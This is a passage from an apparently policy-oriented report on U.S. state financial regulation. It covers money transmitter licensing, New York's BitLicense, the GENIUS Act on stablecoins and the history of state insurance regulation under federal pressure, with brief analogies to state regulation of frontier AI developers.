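- They can work through a bank. Every state exempts federally insured banks, and Scott reports that the 2019 draft of the CSBS model law also exempted banks' agents and service providers.

All of these are forms of regulatory arbitrage, but none involves moving to a more lenient state. Moving would achieve little, because a company in Montana still needs a California license to serve Californians. Van Valkenburgh argues that, for the same reason, no state can attract transmitters with easy rules the way Delaware attracts corporations. Wisconsin was a partial exception. Until 2025, it did not require a license from companies with no physical presence there, according to Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains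 Elusive* (2024), though this helped a company only with its Wisconsin customers.

Working through a bank has its own risks. Synapse, a company that connected financial apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024, and many of the apps' customers could not get their money. CSBS argues that this did not expose a gap in state supervision, because Synapse was not a licensed money transmitter and federal agencies supervise banks' relationships with such companies. That is a fair defense of the state examiners, but the more a license costs, the more reason a start-up has to choose an arrangement they do not supervise.

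### Early attempts at uniformity

In 2000 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by state governments, produced the model statute that Congress had asked for, the Uniform Money Services Act. In 2004 the commission added reciprocity between states that adopted the act, according to the Money Transmitter Regulators Association (MTRA).

Reciprocity helps little if few states join. By Scott's count, only ten states and two territories had adopted the act by 2020, and Texas was the only one of the five most populous states to do so. Even the adopters' laws differed, and CSBS admitted in 2019 that no two states had identical laws. The slow uptake is unsurprising, because a legislature that changes its law to match its neighbors' mostly helps companies based elsewhere.

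State regulators made more progress with paperwork, which they could usually change without a vote in every legislature. They had created a shared licensing system, NMLS, for mortgage companies, and opened it to money transmitters in 2012. A company could file its applications in one place, though each state still made its own decision. By 2017, PYMNTS reported, 18 states had replaced their own periodic reports with a common one.

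### The federal charter that nobody used

In December 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, proposed a much faster solution, a special national bank charter for financial technology companies that made loans or payments but took no deposits. Because federal law exempts national banks from most state licensing requirements, one charter could have replaced 49 licenses. The OCC began accepting applications in July 2018.

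CSBS and New York's Department of Financial Services sued the OCC. They argued that Congress had let it charter only companies in "the business of banking", and that a company that doesn't take deposits is not in that business. A federal judge in New York agreed in 2019. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2021 without deciding whether such a charter was legal, because the OCC had not yet chartered any company in a way that harmed New York.

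No company appears to have received the charter. Applicants would have had to meet bank-like standards and then risk losing the charter in court, while state licenses were expensive but legally safe. In 2020 the OCC also proposed a national license specifically for money transmitters, and Scott warned that it could face the same legal challenge. Congress could have settled the legal dispute by passing a law. It eventually created a federal framework for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, but left ordinary money transmission to the states.

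The charter may still have pushed states to coordinate. In 2017, while fighting the OCC, CSBS launched a program called Vision 2020 to make state supervision more uniform. In 2018 seven states agreed to simplify licensing for financial technology companies, PaymentsJournal reported. Once one state had checked an applicant's business plan, cybersecurity and backgrounds, the others would accept its findings. This saved some work, but another PaymentsJournal article noted that it did not align the states' laws or reduce the number of examinations. In 2020 state regulators announced that large national payments companies would get a single joint examination. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the prospect of losing these companies to a federal regulator helped motivate the states.

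### How one state's rule covers the whole company

CSBS approved a new model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, in August 2021. State regulators and industry experts wrote it together, and it spread much faster than its predecessor. As of November 17, 2026, 31 states had enacted it in full or in part, according to CSBS (2026). That count may be out of date, because CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026) lists 31 states through 2025 and gives effective dates for new laws in Alaska, Delaware, Louisiana and Oklahoma, which would make 35. New York and Florida are not on the list.

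Some states counted as adopting the act "in part" adopted little of it. Rhode Island's 2024 law added only the act's provisions on net worth and permissible investments. Utah is on the CSBS list only because it changed its rules on who controls a financial institution.

In late 2024, CSBS reported that 28 states had adopted the act, enough to cover more than 99 percent of all money transmission by value. The share is so high because a transmitter licensed in any adopting state has to meet the act's financial standards for "the whole company", as CSBS puts it.

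Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million, including $2 million to people in Kansas. Under a firm-wide rule, it must hold $100 million in permissible investments to keep its Kansas license, rather than the $2 million it would need if Kansas protected only its own residents. Customers in New York get the same protection even though New York has not adopted the act.

States had used this method before. Van Valkenburgh quotes an Alaska statute, in force in 2016, that required a company to hold enough investments to cover its obligations in every state. Regulators can also apply the method to a single company. In 2024 Texas required an affiliate of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken to maintain $48 million in capital regardless of where the affiliate operated.

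The 99 percent figure is plausible, but it is a weaker measure of uniformity than it seems, because it counts the business done by companies with a license in at least one adopting state. Nearly every large transmitter meets that test, since a national company needs a license almost everywhere. CSBS (2024) reported 99 percent when it counted 26 adopting states, and the figure is the same with 31. Once a few states had adopted the act, further adoptions could add very little to the figure. Arizona, which enacted the whole act in 2022, might by itself have brought most of the national companies into the count.

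The figure also counts companies when the only adopting states that license them enacted just part of the act, possibly without the financial standards. This probably applies to few large companies. More importantly, the figure leaves out everything in the law except those standards.

### Where adopting states still differ

The law firm Cooley looked at the states that adopted the act in 2024 and concluded that compliance was still generally "a state-by-state proposition". Some states had copied nearly the whole act and others had added pieces of it to their old laws, but both groups made changes.

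| Subject | Model law | Departures Cooley found |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll processing | Needs a license | Exempt in Kansas, Maine, South Carolina, South Dakota and Wisconsin |
| Surety bond | Amount set by a formula | Maine sets a fixed amount |
| Receipts | Required for consumer transfers | Maine and Maryland also require them for business transfers |
| Permissible investments | Standard list | Connecticut keeps some of its own, including gold |
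| Changes to agents' locations | Quarterly report | Vermont wants 30 days' notice and $25 for each new or different location |
| License renewal | Annual fee | Kansas also wants an application more than 30 days before expiry |

Most of these differences are minor on their own. The difference over payroll is more serious because it determines whether a payroll company needs a license at all, and Cooley judged that adoption of the act had made the states less consistent on this point. The states have kept diverging since. Nevada exempted payroll companies in 2025, two years after adopting the act, and in 2026 Nebraska exempted only those that have few employees or pay few workers in the state. Also in 2026, Michigan legislators introduced two versions of the act, one that covered payroll processors and one that exempted them.

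CSBS now acknowledges on its 2026 page about the act that "uneven adoption and interpretation" have led examiners to apply it differently, and it invites requests for common guidance. The guidance issued so far covers technical questions about net worth, such as how to count stablecoins and leases. According to FS Vector's *CSBS Issues MTMA Guidance on Stablecoins and ROU Leases* (2026), this guidance applies to transmitters licensed in any state that has adopted all or part of the act.

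Firm-wide rules work best when states set different levels of the same requirement. A company that holds enough capital for the strictest state, for example, has enough for the rest. Firm-wide rules do not help when states disagree about who needs a license, and a national company still has to file 49 applications. Similarly, a frontier AI developer can use one safety framework everywhere but still has to file separately under each state's law.

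Van Valkenburgh, writing for Coin Center, a group that advocates for cryptocurrency, sees the same mechanism as a defect. He argues that running a separate compliance program for each state usually costs more than applying the strictest program to everyone, so the strictest state sets the rule for the country. That rule may not be the best one, because the state's officials answer only to their own residents and have no reason to consider the costs to everyone else. He would let companies choose a federal license that preempts the state ones.

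He also argues that state regulation is too weak, because each regulator looks after its own residents and ignores the company's overall health. He cites Alabama's $5,000 net worth requirement. This argument is less convincing because, by his own reasoning, a national company has to satisfy the strictest state, so Alabama's low minimum hardly matters to it. The Alaska statute he quotes also shows a state considering a company's nationwide obligations.

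His point about costs is harder to answer. CSBS can show that firm-wide rules protect customers in states that never passed them, but companies and customers in those states also pay for rules they had no vote on. That is probably justified for a basic requirement to hold customers' money in safe assets, but it would be harder to defend for an expensive rule that did little for safety.

### The Sigue failure

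CSBS argues that the state system has prevented runs on money transmitters for decades. It reports that in the second quarter of 2024 the industry owed customers $131 billion and held $200 billion in permissible investments. Those totals are reassuring for the industry as a whole, but a surplus at PayPal would not protect the customers of a smaller company that runs short.

Sigue, a remittance company, is a better test. It operated nationally and had more than 7,000 authorized delegates, the local businesses that act for a licensed transmitter. It already had a poor record, having agreed in 2008 to pay the federal government $15 million over failures in its anti-money-laundering program. Lo used Sigue to illustrate the risk of relying on a license holder to supervise its delegates.

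In March 2024 Sigue came close to insolvency, and state regulators ordered it to stop doing business and return its customers' money. CSBS presents this as evidence that the states can act quickly together, and it is right on that narrow point. In this case dozens of regulators were not too slow or too divided to deal with a failing national company, though critics of state licensing often suggest they would be.

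State regulators may not have noticed the trouble early enough. Quarterly financial reports, regular examinations and minimum net worth requirements are supposed to catch a weak transmitter before it nears insolvency, but they did not prevent Sigue's shutdown. The reserve and the bonds, the part of the system that matters most to customers, should then have protected them. CSBS mentions the order to return customers' money but does not say how much they got back.

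## New York's BitLicense: one strict state and a new technology

In 2015 New York became the first state to write a separate licensing rule for virtual currency businesses. Most other states applied their money transmission laws to bitcoin or did nothing. New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) began an inquiry in 2013 and published three versions of the rule between July 2014 and June 2015, according to Davis Polk's *New York’s Final "BitLicense" Rule*. The same department will house New York's frontier AI office, so the BitLicense is evidence about how that agency regulates and about what happens when one state goes much further than the rest.

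### What the license covers and requires

NYDFS's *Section 200.2* covers five business activities: transmitting virtual currency, holding it for other people, buying and selling it as a customer business, exchanging it, and issuing or controlling a currency. The rule applies to any of these activities that involves New York or a New York resident, wherever the company is located, as Greenberg Traurig's *New York State Releases Final BitLicense Regulation* explains.

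Shops that accept bitcoin and people who invest in it are exempt from the BitLicense, according to Katten's *New York BitLicense Regulations Virtually Certain to Significantly Impact Transactions*. A company with a New York banking charter is also exempt if the department approves. Carter Ledyard notes that companies can therefore apply for a charter as a limited purpose trust company instead of a BitLicense.

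Like a money transmitter, a BitLicense holder has to protect customers' money and open its books to examiners. It also has to:

- hold the same type and amount of virtual currency that it owes customers, without lending or pledging it;
- keep whatever amount of capital the department sets for that particular company;
- run a cybersecurity program with a named officer and yearly penetration tests;
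- get written approval before offering a materially new product or materially changing an old one.

The last requirement matters most for a new technology, because it gives the state a veto over product launches. The Center for Financial Stability complained in *NY Department of Financial Services Releases Final Rules* (2015) that a material change could be, in effect, "anything new about a firm's business". Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who wrote the rule, said he had resisted pressure to ban bitcoin altogether.

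A company that also moves dollars usually needs New York's ordinary money transmitter license as well. Since April 2023 the department has charged virtual currency businesses for the cost of supervising them. In *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023) call the method for calculating these charges a complex set of formulas.

### How long licenses took

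The department has 90 days to decide after receiving a complete application, but it also determines when an application is complete and can extend the deadline.

The department reported 22 applications in the first round. Circle, a payments company, got the first BitLicense in September 2015, three months after the rule took effect. An affiliate of Ripple got the second in June 2016, and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, got the third in January 2017, 19 months into the rule. The Japanese exchange bitFlyer got the fourth in November 2017. Two more companies, itBit and Gemini, had entered the market through trust charters in 2015. By mid-2020 about two dozen companies held a license or a charter, and the department is still approving more. B2C2, a trading firm that serves banks and hedge funds, got its BitLicense in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense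 to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026).

Businesses that applied within the first 45 days could keep serving New Yorkers until the department decided on their applications. The exchange Bittrex applied in August 2015, and the department refused it in April 2019, citing customer accounts under names such as "Elvis Presley" and "Donald Duck". Bittrex disputed the findings. If the department was right, its delay allowed an exchange with poor controls to operate in New York for three years and eight months.

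### The companies that left

Several companies stopped serving New York in the summer of 2015 rather than apply for a BitLicense. They included the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex, the currency-swapping service ShapeShift, and LocalBitcoins, a marketplace where people traded with each other. The New York Business Journal counted at least ten companies that left. None of these five appears to have returned with its own New York license. Later growth came mostly from large companies new to the field, such as Robinhood in 2019 and PayPal in 2020.

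The evidence on why companies left New York is anecdotal, since it consists mostly of announcements by companies that disliked the rule. Kraken said the cost exceeded the value of the New York market. ShapeShift objected to collecting personal information about its customers. An executive at Bitstamp, an exchange that did apply, put the cost of applying at about $100,000. That is more than half the low estimate for getting money transmitter licenses in the whole country, for a license that covers one state. Nobody seems to have counted the start-ups that never tried to enter New York, and they may be the larger loss.

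There is little sign that leaving New York changed how these companies behaved elsewhere. They blocked New Yorkers and kept selling the same service to everyone else. ShapeShift let customers trade without an account until 2018, three years after it left. Kraken's departure also left New York with less information about the exchange. When the state's attorney general sent questionnaires to 13 exchanges in 2018, Kraken refused to answer, saying it did not do business in New York.

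New York had more influence over the companies that stayed. In January 2023 Coinbase agreed to pay the department a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance, after examiners found a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. Coinbase could hardly clear that backlog for New Yorkers alone. So a strict state can raise standards nationally, but only at companies that want its customers enough to stay. The same is true of the firm-wide reserve rules for money transmitters, but those are much less burdensome, so few large companies would leave a state to avoid them.

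### How other states responded

Wyoming and New Hampshire, by contrast, exempted virtual currency from their money transmitter laws, according to the University of San Francisco's *From UMSA to MTMA and Beyond*, a post by a law student. Other states differed on which activities required a license. Bloomberg Tax's *Money Transmission Oversight Too Slow for Crypto* (2023) reports that Washington treated virtual currency as money, while Texas generally did not require a license for trading it. Connecticut licensed exchanges but exempted companies selling virtual currency from their own supply.

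Wyoming also created a new kind of bank charter for digital asset companies, and Kraken won the first one in 2020. Wyoming's exemption applies only to business with people in Wyoming, and Kraken's charter did not get the company back into New York, so these measures offer less room for regulatory arbitrage than they seem to.

No other large state had a comparable regime in force until California's Digital Financial Assets Law began requiring licenses on July 1, 2026, eleven years after the BitLicense. California had planned to start in July 2025, but the legislature gave companies and the regulator another year. Jones Day's *Registration Under California Digital Financial Assets Law Begins March 9* (2026) compares the law to the BitLicense because the California law covers licensing, financial soundness, disclosure and enforcement for business with state residents.

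California seems to have learned from some of New York's problems. Morrison Foerster's *California Digital Assets and Fintech Update* (2026) describes a conditional license for companies that New York approved by January 1, 2025. It also describes exemptions that spare licensed companies a separate money transmission license for some related dollar payments. B2C2, which New York approved in November 2026, missed the cutoff for the conditional license.

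California did copy New York's treatment of companies already in the market. A company that filed a complete application by July 1 can keep operating until the state decides, while one that neither applied nor qualified for an exemption had to stop serving Californians. If California is as slow as New York was, a company could operate there for years before being denied a license, as Bittrex did in New York.

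### Whether the strict rule protected New Yorkers

Several exchanges and lenders failed in 2022 and early 2023. Defenders of the BitLicense point out that FTX US, the American arm of the most notorious of them, was not licensed to serve New York, but the fuller record is mixed.

| Company | Open to New Yorkers? | Customers caught in New York |
|---|---|---|
| FTX US | No | Few or none, if its block worked |
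| Voyager Digital | Not officially | Unclear; state officials alleged it had operated there unlawfully |
| BlockFi | Not for its interest accounts | Probably few |
| Celsius | Yes, without a BitLicense | More than 26,000, according to the attorney general |
| Genesis, through Gemini Earn | Yes, through a company with a New York trust charter | At least 29,000, according to the attorney general |

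FTX US, Voyager and BlockFi were all licensed money transmitters in other states when they failed, so the ordinary license did not stop them from reaching customers. Most states did not react quickly, either. Bloomberg Tax found that Arizona suspended FTX US 73 days after its bankruptcy and Florida took about four months. In May 2023, Iowa and Vermont still listed it as licensed.

New York's stricter rule therefore probably spared some residents a loss, or at least a long wait in bankruptcy court. But it may have done so through delay rather than good judgment. FTX US was seeking a New York trust charter in 2022, and the department had not ruled on it when the company collapsed. Nobody knows whether its examiners would have spotted the fraud. Bittrex is better evidence of good judgment, since New York expelled the exchange four years before its 2023 bankruptcy.

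A license has limited effect if a company can ignore it, as Celsius did. Celsius took deposits of cryptocurrency, promised interest and froze withdrawals in June 2022. New York's attorney general did not sue its founder until January 2023, after the losses had occurred. By late 2024, creditors had recovered about 60 percent of their claims, valued at prices from the time of the bankruptcy.

Gemini Earn is more awkward for the department, which supervised the company that offered it. Gemini, a New York trust company, passed customers' cryptocurrency to Genesis Global Capital, a lender that paid interest on it. The lender had no BitLicense, though a sister company did. Genesis froze withdrawals in November 2022, and Earn customers waited about 18 months to get most of their coins back. In 2024 the department fined Gemini $37 million, partly for failing to check the lender properly.

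The attorney general counted about 230,000 Earn customers, roughly 13 percent of them in New York, which has about 6 percent of the country's population. Gemini is based in New York, which could explain the difference. The BitLicense may also have steered savers toward Earn, which looked approved, by keeping out rival interest accounts.

These cases are too few to settle the question. A proper test would compare losses per resident in New York with losses in similar states, and nobody appears to have published one.

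### A federal rule for stablecoins

Congress acted on a single product, the payment stablecoin, and did not replace the BitLicense. The issuer of a payment stablecoin promises to redeem it for a fixed amount, such as one dollar. In *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*, CSBS's policy director Shrago attributes the timing to growing interest from regulated financial institutions, the difficulty of keeping unregulated coins away from customers, and the danger of a run. He does not mention the cost of state licensing, but he works for the state regulators and would be unlikely to do so.

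The federal *GENIUS Act*, signed on July 18, 2025, makes it a crime to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval. Approved issuers must hold at least a dollar of safe reserves, such as cash or short-term Treasury bills, for each dollar of coins. Issuers can get approval in two ways.

On the federal route, a bank applies through a subsidiary to its usual federal regulator, and a nonbank applies to the OCC. The regulator has 120 days to decide on a substantially complete application, and if it misses the deadline, the application is approved automatically. New York's applicants in 2015 had no such rule.

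Nonbanks and uninsured banks with no more than $10 billion in coins outstanding can use the state route if their state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The state certifies that they are, and a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must then agree unanimously that the rules meet or exceed the federal standards. If the committee doesn't approve the rules, the state gets at least 180 days to fix them and can eventually appeal to a federal court.

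Suppose Florida wins certification and licenses an issuer with $9 billion in coins. The issuer can operate nationally, and Texas cannot require a Texas license to issue its coins. If the total grows to $12 billion, the issuer has 360 days to move to the federal framework, where Florida and the OCC jointly supervise it. Otherwise it must stop issuing new coins until it is back under the limit.

It can also ask the OCC for a waiver and stay under Florida's supervision alone. The act creates a presumption in favor of a waiver if the state has won certification, had its own digital asset regime at least 90 days before the act, and had already approved an issuer. This provision appears to fit New York best. Congress may have overridden New York's power to license out-of-state issuers, but it also gave New York a good chance of keeping its own large issuers under state supervision.

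| Business | Who licenses it | Can another state require its own license for this business? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal nonbank issuer, or subsidiary of an insured bank | Federal regulator | No |
| State issuer with up to $10 billion in coins, from a certified state | Home state | No |
| State issuer above $10 billion, from a certified state | Home state, with federal oversight unless waived | No |
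| Exchange that sells stablecoins | Each state that requires a license | Yes |

The act leaves every state's consumer protection laws in place, so it displaces much less than a general ban on state regulation would. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (2026), written by lawyers, stresses that the act covers only the issuing of stablecoins. According to the article, it is unclear whether a federal charter would displace the BitLicense or California's law for a company's other activities. An exchange that lists both bitcoin and stablecoins has therefore gained little from the act.

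Under the act, though, the choice of state matters more for issuers than for money transmitters, because approval in one state now lets an issuer operate nationwide. This gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient state. The similarity test is meant to prevent that, but it also leaves states less room to experiment.

### Putting the act into effect

In April, the Treasury Department's *GENIUS Act Broad-Based Principles* (2026) proposed how to judge whether a state's stablecoin rules are similar enough to federal ones. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Principles for Acceptable State Stablecoin Regimes* (2026), states could differ on matters such as data formats and internal timelines, but not in ways that changed the substance. Shrago objects that this would make states follow the OCC almost exactly. Treasury does not appear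 to have issued a final version by early December.

Shrago's complaint about capital is more surprising, because it suggests the federal regulator may be more lenient than the states. The OCC expected most issuers under its proposed rule to hold between $6 million and $25 million in capital, while state money transmission laws can require more than $300 million from the largest issuers. Shrago has an interest in making the federal route look weak, but the gap is large enough that an issuer choosing between the two would notice it.

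Federal agencies missed the July 2026 deadline for most of the GENIUS Act regulations. The OCC finished its main rule on October 21, and both the rule and the act take effect on January 18, 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). A separate OCC rule on money laundering and sanctions is still to come. Treasury did not propose rules for sellers until August, according to Cohn (2026) in *Treasury proposes GENIUS Act rules on who can sell stablecoin*. From July 2028, exchanges will generally be able to offer Americans only coins from approved issuers, with an exception for some foreign ones.

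The OCC received 40 applications for new bank charters between January 2025 and August 2026, and 23 of them involved digital assets, according to Orrick's *Comptroller Gould highlights digital asset efforts* (2026). By contrast, the OCC's financial technology charter went unused. Clear authority from Congress probably explains part of the difference, though the 23 applicants may not all be stablecoin issuers.

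States are also adapting. Georgia, Florida and Delaware wrote similar requirements into law in 2026, while Alabama and Maryland told their regulators to adopt them. In June, New York proposed stablecoin rules that Shrago says largely mirror the OCC's. California repealed the stablecoin chapter of its Digital Financial Assets Law on June 30, the day before licensing began.

State approval still has some value even for a company too large for the state route. Circle, whose dollar coin is well above the $10 billion threshold, obtained a New York trust charter in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Adds New York Trust Charter to Growing Slate of Licenses* (2026).

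## Insurance: state regulation under the threat of federal law

The GENIUS Act lets a state keep licensing stablecoin issuers only if its rules match the federal ones. Congress has set similar conditions on state insurance regulation since 1945. It usually does so through conditional preemption, in which federal law displaces state rules only if the states fail to meet a stated condition by a deadline. Insurance therefore provides the longest record of how states respond when Congress threatens to displace their rules.

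### How insurance came to the states

Insurers originally wanted federal regulation. *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (Randall, 1999) recounts how several New York companies set out in the 1860s to escape state rules through a test case. They hired Samuel Paul as their agent in Virginia but refused to deposit the bond the state required. Paul sold policies without a license, and Virginia convicted him. The companies argued that only Congress could regulate a business that crossed state lines. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy "was not a transaction of commerce", which left regulation to the states.

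Some state officials were uneasy about this too. In 1871 New York's insurance superintendent invited his counterparts in other states to a meeting, and 19 states sent representatives. The group became the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A newspaper reported at the time that its members would seek laws that were "not reciprocal, but identical". *Regulating the Robots* (Hennosy, 2025), a trade column by a former NAIC employee, gives a less flattering account, in which the private cartels that then controlled insurance summoned the officials to cut their own compliance costs. Both accounts could be true, since national companies and overworked state regulators would each gain from identical laws.

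The arrangement lasted until a bribery scandal in Missouri. The state had resisted higher fire insurance rates, and 139 companies sued. In the late 1930s its insurance superintendent settled with them on generous terms in return for bribes. The companies had been setting rates together through multistate bureaus, so Missouri's attorney general took the matter to the Department of Justice. A grand jury indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association and its 198 member companies for fixing prices. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that insurance was interstate commerce after all. Federal antitrust law now applied to insurers, and some immediately challenged the states' taxes on premiums.

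The NAIC drafted a bill to restore state control, and Congress passed a very similar one, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which President Roosevelt signed in March 1945. The act contains an unusual clause, which lawyers call reverse preemption, under which state laws regulating the business of insurance prevail over conflicting federal statutes. Congress can still override these state laws, but only with a statute that "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

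The act also suspended federal antitrust law for insurers until 1948. After that, antitrust law would apply wherever a state did not regulate the business itself. The moratorium ended on schedule, though Hennosy complains that even well-informed people think it is still running. The exemption that remains depends on continued state regulation. NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* explains that competing insurers rely on this exemption to pool data on past claims through shared organizations, which would violate antitrust law without state supervision. In January 2021 Congress removed the exemption for health and dental insurers.

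This was the first use of conditional preemption in insurance. Before the act, most states had some control over insurance rates, but its scope and enforcement varied widely. In response to the act, the NAIC and an industry committee wrote model rating laws, and most states had enacted them by the early 1950s. The condition was easy to meet, though, because the act required a state to regulate insurance but not to do it well.

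### How the NAIC works without legal power

The NAIC is a private association of the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It cannot give orders to a state or fine an insurer. It also depends on insurers for money. In 1991, 46 percent of its revenue came from the fees they paid to file data, and about 5 percent came from state contributions.

The oldest method of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the model law, which each legislature may enact, alter or ignore. By April 1991, the NAIC had written about 200 model laws and regulations. In testimony to Congress that year, GAO official Richard Fogel called the states' record of adopting them "mediocre to poor" (Fogel 1991, *Insurance Regulation*). Four states had adopted a 1985 model on dealing with insurers in hazardous financial condition. States also changed the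 models they did adopt. Every state had a fund to pay claims against failed property insurers, but the limit on an ordinary claim was $100,000 in Georgia and $1 million in New York.

As with money transmitters, the regulators had more success with paperwork than with statutes. Every state uses the NAIC's annual financial statement, so the NAIC can change what insurers report without waiting for fifty legislatures. In 1980 it recommended that insurers get independent yearly audits, but by the end of the decade only 15 states required them. The NAIC then added the audit to the requirements for the annual statement, so the audit requirement applied in every state.

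Accreditation, which began in 1990, works by giving insurers a reason to lobby their own legislatures. Every five years a team reviews a state's insurance department, and a committee of commissioners decides whether its laws, staff and examinations meet minimum standards for keeping insurers solvent. An insurer's main supervisor is its domicile, the state where it is legally based. Other states rely on the domicile's examinations, but from 1994 accredited states were supposed to reject examinations by unaccredited states.

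If Ohio lost its accreditation, an Ohio insurer that sold policies in 30 other states might have to pay for extra examinations by many of them. The insurer could press Ohio's legislature to pass the laws it needed for accreditation, or move its domicile and take jobs and tax revenue with it. Insurance Journal's *Wash. Commissioner Earns National Accreditation for State Agency* (2001) described the same risk for Safeco, an insurer based in Washington State. But the sanction had a large loophole, because an accredited state could accept an unaccredited state's examination report if an examiner from any accredited state had taken part and vouched for it. The regional teams that examined large insurers usually included such an examiner.

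Risk-based capital is more precise. In 1991 a life insurer needed a minimum surplus of $200,000 in Colorado and $2 million in Connecticut, regardless of the risks it took. The NAIC replaced such fixed amounts with a formula that calculates a benchmark from each insurer's own business and investments. Regulators divide the insurer's actual capital by that benchmark, which they call the authorized control level. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* and the study notes of The Infinite Actuary, an exam-preparation company, set out the consequences. For an insurer with a benchmark of $50 million, they would be:

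| Insurer's capital | Ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 320% | None |
| $120 million | 240% | A trend test, which can lead to action if the insurer's position is getting worse |
| $90 million | 180% | The insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem |
| $60 million | 120% | The insurer must submit a plan, and the regulator can order changes |
| $40 million | 80% | The regulator may take control |
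| $30 million | 60% | The regulator must normally take control |

Fixed steps make it harder for a regulator to put off an unpleasant decision, and such delays had been a serious problem. GAO collected dates for 122 insolvent property and casualty insurers and found that in 71 percent of cases, the state had taken no formal action until after the company was insolvent.

### "Failed Promises" and the threat of a federal regulator

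The NAIC created its accreditation program and risk-based capital standards in response to a wave of insurer failures. An average of about six property and casualty insurers went into liquidation each year from 1970 to 1983, compared with 24 a year from 1984 to 1989. Over the same periods, the average for life insurers rose from about five a year to 19.

In 1990 a House subcommittee published the results of its investigation in *Failed Promises*, which blamed greed, fraud and reckless underpricing at the companies, and regulators who had not stopped them in time. Congressional investigators found that most states did not verify insurers' annual statements, half did not use actuaries in examinations, and some did no background checks on people applying to run an insurer. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who led the inquiry, introduced bills in 1992 and 1993 to create a federal solvency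 commission. Its standards would have preempted the states' own, but the states would have kept control of rates and policy terms.

The NAIC had started work well before those bills. Congress opened its inquiry in May 1988, and by September the NAIC was designing the accreditation program, according to the NAIC's *Accreditation*. Members openly acknowledged their motive, and Ohio's commissioner told a 1991 meeting that strong state departments were the only way of "staving off the federal regulation".

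Adoption was quick compared with the previous century. The NAIC accredited its first two states, Florida and New York, in December 1990. It had accredited 19 by June 1993 (Fogel 1993, *Insurance Regulation*) and 32 by that December (vLex, *NAIC Reports 32 States Now Certified Under Its Accreditation Program*). The model law on examinations, which contained the sanction for unaccredited states, spread from one state to 26 in about two years.

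These counts overstate how much the states agreed on. A state could pass with a law that was "substantially similar" to the model, and the NAIC rarely defined what that meant. For example, after a holding company drained its insurance subsidiaries to pay its own debts, the NAIC tightened its model to require approval for any dividend above the insurer's yearly income or 10 percent of its surplus, whichever was less. Many states kept an older rule that used whichever was greater.

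For an insurer with a $200 million surplus and $50 million of income, the strict rule requires approval for dividends above $20 million, and the lenient rule for dividends above $50 million. In 1991 the NAIC announced that accreditation required the strict rule. Insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, and the NAIC agreed to accept eight alternatives. Accreditation was meant to bring weak states up to a minimum standard, but this change also let strong states relax their rules. Six states that already had the strict rule then adopted, or considered adopting, the looser language.

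Resistance to the accreditation program grew as the program became more demanding. In March 1993 the NAIC suspended New York's accreditation because the chair of the state senate's insurance committee had blocked two model laws. Yet the NAIC told Congress that same year that New York had "an excellent department". The chair proposed retaliating against any state that penalized New York's insurers. State Farm and other insurers withheld part of their fees, and by November 1996 companies owed the NAIC more than $1.8 million.

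The federal threat had largely disappeared by then. Republicans won Congress in 1994 and Dingell lost his committee chairmanship. Randall found that after 1993 the NAIC mostly postponed new standards and weakened old ones. In 1996 it let states meet a standard through an established practice instead of a law, which helped several more departments qualify.

### The 1999 ultimatum on agent licensing

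Insurance agents needed a license from each state where they sold policies, much as money transmitters do. In November 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which let banks, securities firms and insurers combine. Under the act, a new national body would license agents who worked across state lines unless a majority of states adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing rules within three years. Randall described this plan while it was still a bill.

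Reciprocity was the easier option because a state could keep rules that differed from its neighbors' as long as it licensed out-of-state agents in good standing at home without adding substantial requirements of its own. The NAIC wrote a model licensing law, and in 2002, before the deadline, it certified 35 states as reciprocal. The target was 29, a majority of the states, the District of Columbia and the territories combined. There seems to be no reliable count of how many would have qualified in 1999.

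The national body was therefore not created, but reciprocity remained incomplete. By 2009 about 47 states were reciprocal, but California and Florida, two of the largest markets, were not. One obstacle was that some states wanted to run fingerprint checks on out-of-state agents, and reciprocity would have meant trusting weaker checks elsewhere. Their objection was reasonable, and the ultimatum gave them no reason to drop it, because a state that held out faced no penalty once 29 other jurisdictions had acted.

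Congress legislated again in January 2015, creating the national licensing body with no condition for the states to meet. A decade later the body had still not licensed anyone. A federal replacement that is not operating is a weak threat to the states and does not help agents.

### The 2017 agreement on reinsurance collateral

The third threat came from a trade dispute. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover their own losses, and much of it comes from Europe. States traditionally let an American insurer take full credit for a foreign reinsurer's promise only if the reinsurer posted collateral in the United States for everything it owed. European companies had objected for years. Florida and New York had reduced the requirement for financially strong reinsurers, and a 2011 NAIC model law let other states do the same, but the collateral required still depended on the state and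 the reinsurer's rating.

In September 2017 the United States signed an agreement with the European Union that ended the collateral requirement for reinsurers that met certain conditions, including having at least $250 million in capital. The states had until September 1, 2022 to change their laws. After that, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office could preempt any state law that treated a qualifying European reinsurer worse than an American one. The reverse preemption clause did not protect the states, because this power came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which expressly dealt with insurance.

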